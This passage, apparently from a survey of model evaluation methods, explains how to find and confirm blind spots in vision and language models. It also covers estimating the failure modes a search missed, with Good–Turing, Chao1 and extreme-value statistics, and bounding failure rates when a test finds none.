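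1. It goes through a large collection of captions and keeps the 150 pairs that CLIP embeds most alike, provided that a separate language encoder gives them a similarity below 0.7.
2. GPT-4 reads the pairs and describes what kinds of difference CLIP ignores.
3. GPT-4 writes new pairs for each description, and the program checks whether CLIP embeds those alike too.

The search found 14 patterns, including negation and the difference between "a few" and "many". The language model produced only two of the 14 without the collected pairs, so it was not just repeating known weaknesses. Tong and colleagues then gave 100 of the new pairs to image generators, most of which used CLIP to encode the prompt. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of the pairs, compared with about 20% for a baseline that started from random pairs of captions.

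*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applied the same idea to images, looking for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a network trained on images alone. People then wrote questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model scores a point only if it answers both questions of a pair correctly, so random guessing gives 25%. Most models of the time scored below that, and only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above it.

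CLIP's own low scores are partly a result of the selection, as with OODBench. The method also cannot find differences that its second encoder, DINOv2, misses as well.

Scores have since risen a great deal. Wizwand's *vision understanding*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists 86.33% for GPT-5. This matches 259 correct answers to the 300 single questions; it cannot be a score for pairs, because 86.33% of 150 is 129.5. The 41 wrong answers could fall in 21 to 41 pairs, so GPT-5 would score between 73% and 86% under the original rule. People answered 95.7% of the single questions correctly.

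In a version of the benchmark for CLIP-type models, the model has to match two pictures with two descriptions. The best model in 2024 scored 39.3%. *Adaptive Global and Fine-Grained Perceptual Fusion for MLLM Embeddings* (2026) reports 61.5% for an embedding model built on a language model that takes images. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reports 12.6% and 17.8% for two versions of OpenAI's original CLIP. It also cautions against reading much into the score for any single kind of detail, since each score is based on only 15 pairs and one pair changes it by 6.67 points.

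Newer tests still find similar weaknesses in much stronger models. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered 27.5% of the counting questions and 65.4% of the colour questions correctly. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 13 to 19 points higher than GPT-5 on three groups of tasks. Each benchmark has its own questions, so these scores are not comparable with MMVP scores.

### Checking a generated failure

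A generated failure should count as a blind spot only after someone has checked that the reference answer is right. Five annotators, all from computer science, reviewed a sample of ProbeLLM's questions and judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. Wrong references are more common among the failures than in the whole set of questions. If the other 6.4% were all wrong and DeepSeek-v3.2 was marked wrong on all of those questions, they would account for about 18% of its failures in a search with a 36% error rate. Specialised questions are also harder to check. One of GPT-5.2's failure clusters concerned hyperfine splitting, a topic in spectroscopy that few computer scientists know well.

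Revelio's indoor results have a larger problem of this kind. Two of the researchers reviewed 200 answers, and 21 were wrong according to the rules. In four of these, the image lacked something it should have shown, such as spilled water beside a tipped glass. In seven more, the reviewers found the label debatable because the safety cover on an outlet near a toddler was hard to see. So only ten of the 21 were clear mistakes. Covered outlets also appear in many of the indoor failure modes that the search ranked highest.

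The input also has to be something the model could plausibly receive. Some of Revelio's driving scenes place a large container two metres in front of a car moving at 15 miles per hour. The researchers' simulations show that even full braking cannot prevent a collision, and a real driving system would normally have seen the container earlier. In a follow-up analysis, one of the simulator's town maps was among the five hardest concepts for all six models. A map is not a hazard, so the way that town looks may be causing errors that would not occur on real roads.

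Even with valid tests, a few failures can be luck. Suppose a model's true failure rate on a set of conditions is 30%, half of Revelio's threshold. The chance that it still reaches 60% depends on the number of pictures:

| Pictures tested | Chance of reaching 60% |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.5% |

A search over 200 sets can therefore produce many false failure modes from five pictures each. Chaudhary and colleagues retested the ten worst sets from each search on 20 fresh pictures per set. The table gives the average failure rate:

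| Setting and model | Random search | Beam search | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, Gemini 3 Flash | 48.5% | 78.0% | 96.0% |
| Driving, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| Indoor, Gemini 3 Flash | 18.5% | 51.5% | 75.0% |
| Indoor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.5% | 2.2% | 74.5% |
| Indoor, GLM-4.6V-Flash | 4.0% | 17.0% | 42.5% |

The driving failures mostly recurred in the retest. Many indoor ones did not, although some of the ten sets had never reached a 60% failure rate, because some searches found fewer than ten failure modes. That does not explain Claude Sonnet's 2.2% failure rate, because beam search had flagged about 16 sets for that model. A set with a true failure rate of 2.2% would fail on three of five pictures only about once in 10,000 tries, so the images or questions probably differed between the search and the retest.

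Retesting only confirms that the model fails on such inputs. To learn how much this matters, the evaluator needs to know how common they are, preferably from a random sample of user requests. Suppose a chatbot fails on 40% of fresh requests with a double negative, and 30 of 2,000 sampled requests contain one. The failure then affects about 0.4 × 1.5% = 0.6% of requests. If none of the 2,000 contained a double negative, the true share of requests with one would probably be below 0.15%, since with a larger share, the chance of finding at least one would have been more than 95%. If the product has no users yet, the evaluator needs a trial run to make this estimate.

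Developers can keep confirmed failures and rerun them after every change to check whether old failures have returned. These cases should stay separate from the random sample, because an average over both would depend on how many failures the search added. In a study with 16 participants, Lee and Kahng found that people using their tool built larger test sets and wrote more specific instructions for the model than people using a simpler tool.

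## Estimating how many failures remain unfound

The list of blind spots found by a search doesn't show how many it missed. Failure coverage is the share of a model's failure modes that a search has found. It can be measured by number, with every mode weighted equally, or by probability, with each mode weighted by the share of failures it causes. If one mode causes 91% of a model's failures and nine others cause 1% each, a search that finds only the largest has a coverage of 10% by number and 91% by probability.

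### Scores on planted slices

Researchers who plant the blind spots themselves, as in SpotCheck, can count how many a method finds. Two common scores measure something slightly different. Konforti and colleagues used both in their tests of CB-SLICE:

- **Precision@10:** For each planted slice, find the group whose ten most typical pictures include the most members of that slice, and record their share of the ten. The score is the average over all planted slices.
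- **Matched group frequency:** Take the same groups and compute the share of all their pictures that belong to the matching slice. The score is again the average.

With one type of tested model, Domino's groups on Waterbirds had a precision@10 of 72% and a matched group frequency of 17%. About seven of the top ten pictures came from the right slice, but most of the group did not. Someone who looks at those ten pictures may guess the slice correctly, but the model's accuracy on the whole group mostly reflects pictures from outside the slice.

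Neither score measures recall, which is the share of the slice that the group contains. Suppose a model misclassifies 180 night photographs, and a method returns a group of 60 pictures. Ten of the 60 are misclassified night photographs, and eight of those are in the group's top ten. Precision@10 is 80% and matched group frequency is 17%, but recall is 6%.

A high average can also hide a slice that the method missed completely. With five planted slices, average precision@10 is 80% if the method finds four perfectly and the fifth not at all. If the fifth slice causes half of the errors, the four found slices account for at most the other half. Returning many groups also raises the score, because only the best match for each slice counts. If a slice makes up 20% of the pictures, the best of 20 random groups will usually have four or five pictures from that slice in its top ten.

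### Unseen failure modes as unseen species

Nobody knows how many real failure modes a model has. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many insect species in a rainforest they haven't caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of random inputs. It treats each input as a captured insect and each distinct behaviour of the software as a species. For a foundation model, we can treat each failure as an insect and each failure mode as a species.

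Suppose mode i causes a share p_i of all failures, and an evaluator collects n failures independently. The chance that none of them belongs to mode i is (1 − p_i)ⁿ. The missing mass is the probability that the next failure belongs to a mode not yet seen, and its expected value is

E[missing mass] = Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i)ⁿ

The evaluator doesn't know the p_i, but can count f₁, the number of modes seen exactly once. Mode i appears exactly once with probability n · p_i (1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹, so

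E[f₁] / n = Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only in the exponent, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is f₁/n, the number of modes seen once divided by the number of failures. *Forking* (2026) gives the exact version of the identity, in which the expected number of modes seen once in n + 1 failures, divided by n + 1, equals the expected missing mass after n failures. The usual estimate is therefore too high on average, by at most 1/n.

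Estimating the number of unseen modes, f₀, is harder, because a sample can't distinguish a few unseen modes from thousands of extremely rare ones. The Chao1 estimate gives a lower bound. If mode i occurs λ_i times on average in a sample of this size, and its count follows a Poisson distribution, then the expected values of f₀, f₁ and 2f₂ are the sums of e^(−λ_i), λ_i e^(−λ_i) and λ_i² e^(−λ_i). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives E[f₁]² ≤ E[f₀] · 2E[f₂], so

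total modes ≥ modes seen + f₁² / (2f₂), approximately

where f₂ is the number of modes seen exactly twice. If f₂ is zero, Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, uses f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 for the second term.

In an invented example, an evaluator sorts 200 random failures into 31 modes, of which 12 occur once and five occur twice. The missing mass is about 12/200 = 6%, and the total number of modes is at least about 31 + 12²/(2 × 5) ≈ 45. The modes found therefore account for about 94% of failures, but at most about 68% of all modes.

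Both figures are uncertain. For independent failures, the standard error of the missing mass is roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, or 2.3 percentage points here, so a 95% interval runs from about 1% to 11%. A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes one that limits the error, with probability 1 − γ, to

1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ) / n)

With 200 failures and γ = 0.05, this allows an error of 36 points. It takes 20,000 failures to reduce it to 3.6.

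The same counts can predict the benefit of more testing. Using Böhme's formula with f̂₀, the estimated number of unseen modes, another m failures should reveal

f̂₀ · [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n·f̂₀ + f₁))ᵐ]

new modes. For another 200 failures in the invented case, this gives about eight new modes, and the missing mass would fall to about 2.6%. Böhme notes that ecologists normally advise against predicting beyond double the original sample, which is the limit reached here.

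Böhme's own example shows how such estimates behave in practice. He ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on a library that reads JPEG pictures, and counted each path through the program as a species:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
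| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

Chao1 estimates a total of about 5,200 paths from the 24-hour figures. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the estimate was too low, as a lower bound can be, but only by about 4%.

### The definition of a failure mode

These estimates depend on how finely the evaluator divides the failures. Someone else might sort the same 200 failures by more specific causes:

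| | Coarse modes | Fine modes |
|---|---|---|
| Modes seen | 31 | 70 |
| Seen once | 12 | 40 |
| Seen twice | 5 | 12 |
| Missing mass | 6% | 20% |
| Lower bound on total modes | 45 | 137 |

Both columns describe the same model and the same failures, grouped differently. A miscounted bicycle is familiar if "miscounts objects" is one mode, but new if miscounting birds and miscounting cars are separate modes. A missing mass therefore means little unless the evaluator publishes the rule for assigning failures to modes. A sensible rule is to treat failures as one mode if a single fix would probably correct them all.

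Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the same effect in real data. They divided motion-sensor recordings of two people into 1,533 short windows. Defining a state by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of the data in poorly represented states rose with each refinement. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data was in states with fewer than five examples.

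Pal and colleagues calculated the 95% figure by treating each state's share of the sample as its true probability, which assigns zero probability to every state they hadn't seen. It is therefore not a Good–Turing estimate, although the paper describes its framework that way. It is also not an error rate, because a model may work well on a state with few examples.

### Searches that follow earlier failures

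Good–Turing assumes that the probabilities p_i stay the same while the evaluator collects failures. Most search tools for generating new tests break this assumption by design, because they look for more failures near those already found.

In the invented case, suppose a tool writes three variations of each of the 12 failures whose mode had occurred only once, and the model fails on all of them. There are now 236 failures and no singletons, so the estimated missing mass drops from 6% to zero, even though the variations provide no information about the modes still unseen. ProbeLLM's local search could have this effect, so its failures are unsuitable for a Good–Turing estimate. Its number of clusters is no substitute for the estimate. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between that number and the error rate, but a search that collects more failures will tend to form more clusters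 anyway.

The fuzzer AFL is also adaptive, since it keeps inputs that reached new code and modifies them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* found that the standard estimators "systematically and substantially under-estimate the true risk" in adaptive campaigns, although in Böhme's earlier tests on six programs the estimates still became more accurate as the fuzzer ran. An engineer who relies on these estimators might stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the acceptable risk.

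Samples can also depend on each other without any adaptive search. *Just Wing It* (2024) analyses sequences in which each item tends to repeat the one before it. Few species then appear exactly once, and when there are many species, the Good–Turing estimate stays too low however long the sequence gets. Consecutive messages from one user could have the same effect. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) reports that Good–Turing instead overestimates the risk when it ignores dependencies in code, such as a line that runs only if an earlier condition holds. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that even with independent samples, the relative error may not shrink as the sample grows unless the distribution of species meets certain conditions.

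A simple way to avoid adaptive bias is to use the search to find failure modes and a separate random sample to measure what it missed. Suppose the evaluator lists the modes found by the search, then checks 5,000 random user requests and finds 200 failures. If 30 of them fit no mode on the list, the list misses about 15% of failures, weighted by how often they occur, with a 95% margin of about five percentage points. This calculation needs no species formula, and it also gives the rate of unlisted failures per request, which is 30 in 5,000, or 0.6%.

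Any such estimate holds only for the inputs the evaluator sampled. Böhme compares a fuzzer's limits to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. The estimate also covers only failures the evaluator can recognise. If a judge model accepts one kind of wrong answer, that failure mode never enters the sample, even as a singleton.

### How fast new modes appear

An evaluator who knew how the number of modes grows with the number of failures could predict when to stop. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, propose a logarithmic limit for language models used in one fixed setting, with the same kinds of task, users and tools. After T failures, they postulate, the number of modes found is at most

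A + σ · ln T

until it reaches the total for that setting. A and σ are constants. They estimate σ from published lists of error types, which have roughly 8 to 20 categories for between 10,000 and 300,000 failures. With A set to zero, σ is the number of categories divided by ln T, which gives values from 0.87 to 1.85.

If the limit is close to the true curve and σ is 1.85, finding five more modes takes about 15 times as many failures, because e^(5/1.85) ≈ 15. Finding ten more takes about 220 times as many, so further searching would soon stop being worthwhile.

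The published lists can't test this prediction. Each gives one total at one sample size, and many curves pass through a single point. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a rival, Heaps' law, under which the number of modes grows as a power of T, typically between T^0.4 and T^0.6. The table starts from 17 modes in 10,000 failures and compares the two:

| | Logarithmic, σ = 1.85 | Heaps' law, T^0.5 |
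|---|---|---|
| Failures needed for 22 modes | about 150,000 | about 17,000 |
| Failures needed for 27 modes | about 2.2 million | about 25,000 |
| Chance that the next failure is a new mode, after 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.09% |

The two laws give very different estimates of how many failures it takes to find more modes. Under both, the next failure will almost certainly belong to a known mode, so the choice between them matters much less when coverage is measured by probability.

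The categories are also very coarse. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which two error types accounted for 86% of failures on a set of Python programming tasks. One of these, AssertionError, usually means only that the program ran and gave a wrong answer, which can have many causes. Researchers tend to choose a manageable number of categories, whatever the size of the dataset. With finer grouping, σ can be much larger. ProbeLLM grouped about 240 failures of Llama 3.1 8B into 19 clusters, which would require a σ of about 3.5 if A is zero, though the comparison is loose because ProbeLLM searches adaptively.

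Arbuzov and colleagues describe how to test the logarithmic limit by taking a large set of failures from one setting, fixing the rule for assigning modes, and counting the modes in random subsamples of increasing size. Until someone does this, the limit is a reasonable hypothesis but not a basis for deciding when to stop looking for failures.

### Neuron coverage

A fuzzer can estimate the risk of a crash even if it has never found one, because it counts program paths. Böhme treats each path as a species, and a crash on a known path as a new species. If the fuzzer has found no crash, any future crash must belong to an unseen species, so the chance of finding a new species is an upper bound on the chance of a crash. In the JPEG example, this bound was about 0.8 in a million after 24 hours.

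Neural networks have no obvious equivalent of paths, since an ordinary network performs much the same calculations on every input. In 2017, the developers of a testing tool called DeepXplore proposed counting neurons instead. If a set of tests activates more of a network's neurons, the reasoning went, it explores more of the network's behaviour. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, examined whether this works for language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They compared seven criteria:

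| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| NC | The share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one text |
| KMNC | The share of sections of each neuron's normal range that at least one text reaches |
| NBC | Outputs above or below the range seen on training data |
| SNAC | Outputs above that range only |
| NLC and NLC+ | How the outputs of neurons in the same layer vary together |
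| CC | The share of causal links between layers that the tests reveal |

The classification experiments started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. Small changes to their spelling or wording produced two further sets of 5,000 texts each. The model still classified the texts in the noise set correctly but misclassified those in the error set. If coverage tracks failures, adding the error set should raise it much more than adding the noise set.

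For the two models that, like GPT, only generate text from left to right, these were some of the average gains:

| Criterion | Gain from noise | Gain from errors |
|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |
| NBC | 21.6 points | 22.1 points |
| SNAC | 21.8 points | 22.6 points |

Across the models, errors added only about 0.3 points more than noise. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so errors have some effect, but most of the gain came from adding new texts of any kind. NLC and NLC+ showed no consistent difference.

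On BERT, the original 5,000 texts already activated 100% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.25, and the model had classified them all correctly. A test set can therefore reach full neuron coverage without containing any failures.

Coverage was better at measuring variety. It ranked a varied set of texts above sets of near-copies in 26 of 33 comparisons, and in 30 of 33 it rose as expected when the texts came from two classes instead of one. Guiding test generation with neuron coverage produced slightly more failures. The increase is reported as 4.56% in the paper's abstract and 3.35% in its introduction.

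All the errors in this experiment came from deliberately altered texts, so it doesn't directly measure how well neuron coverage finds ordinary blind spots. But an evaluator has no evidence that high coverage indicates few remaining failures.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose an evaluator tries 3,000 random requests and the model handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

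p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

A rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures per million uses. The result can't rule out rates below that level, but it doesn't show that the rate is that high. Since the bound is roughly 3/n, lowering it to one failure per million uses would take about three million trials without a failure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind. Suppose an evaluator considers two failure rates equally likely, one twice as high as the other, and then sees no failures in 520 trials:

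| Possible failure rates | Probability of the higher rate before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 50% | 7% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 50% | 44% |

The same test can provide strong evidence about common failures and almost none about rare ones. Kaur calculates that 299 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at the usual 95% confidence level. Much rarer failures soon require an impractically large benchmark, so it is more efficient to use a method that provokes the failure more often in weak models than in sound ones. A method that provokes it equally often in both provides no evidence about whether a model is weak or sound, even if it provokes many failures.

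The bound also requires independent trials. If the 3,000 requests are 30 rewordings each of 100 questions, and the model always passes or fails all rewordings of a question together, there are only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3%. The requests must also resemble those in actual use, and the scoring rule must detect the failures. If a judge detects only 76% of them, a bound of 0.1% on detected failures corresponds to a bound of about 0.13% on all failures.

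### Prompts that fail only sometimes

Many language models generate words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed several times and then fail. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, it passes all ten of ten trials with probability 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how many such prompts a short test misses. They ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark five times each on two small open-weight models, then 150 times each in a separate run:

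| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate over all answers, 5 trials | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate over all answers, 150 trials | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once, 5 trials | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once, 150 trials | 1,554 | 290 |

Five trials were enough to measure the average rate, because they produced more than 28,000 answers per model. But they missed at least half of the prompts that failed in the longer run. Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen passed all five trials, 790 (16%) failed at least once in 150 trials.

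Running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which prompts were worth running that often. They trained a classifier on the results of the five-trial run, using each prompt's wording and embedding. The classifier ranked the prompts that had passed all five trials, and its training data excluded the prompt being ranked and any others with the same intent. Testing the top 10% found 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random choice. For Qwen, this was about 200 failing prompts instead of 79 for the same number of trials.

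A much simpler rule, which doesn't require training a classifier, worked nearly as well. It ranks prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed, and it found 24.0% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 16.8% for Gemma. At that budget, both methods leave about three-quarters or more of the known hidden failures unfound, and they are likely to miss failures unlike any seen so far. The 150-trial run doesn't give a complete list either, because a prompt that fails 0.1% of the time passes all 150 trials with probability 0.86.

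Repeated trials also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. The automatic judge agreed with a person on 80% of 200 answers. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, a prompt that never fails still has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm in 150 trials, which is close to Qwen's 16%. Gemma's 3.8% suggests that false alarms were rarer than one in 1,000, at least on Gemma's answers. But a person should check the flagged answers before anyone counts those prompts as hidden failures.

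### Forecasting the worst prompt

Even a prompt that has never failed can be informative if the evaluator can measure its small probability of failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict the worst case among far more prompts than they tested. Their method draws on extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

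For each of m prompts, they measure the probability p that the model produces a given unwanted output, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They assume that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ is a straight line, aψ + b. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that about one prompt in n should exceed:

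ψ_n = −(ln n + b) / a

Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The value of −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 2/3. Continuing the pattern gives:

| One prompt in | −ln p | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
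| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |

The last two rows are forecasts from a test of only 1,000 prompts. Small risks across many prompts matter as well as the worst prompt, because they add up. If 10,000 prompts each fail 0.01% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The table compares the method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores:

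| | Extreme-value method | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The extreme-value forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Since the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The method is therefore useful for spotting a risk that grows quickly with the number of prompts, but a single low forecast is weak evidence of safety. Each line is fitted to only ten points, and repeating the forecast on several separate test sets would show how much it varies.

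The forecasts assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, so they don't account for new kinds of user or request. Most of the experiments calculated p from the model's word probabilities. An evaluator without access to those probabilities has to estimate p by repeated sampling, which takes millions of answers if p is one in a million. The evaluator must also name the unwanted output in advance, so the method can't forecast a failure mode that nobody has thought of.
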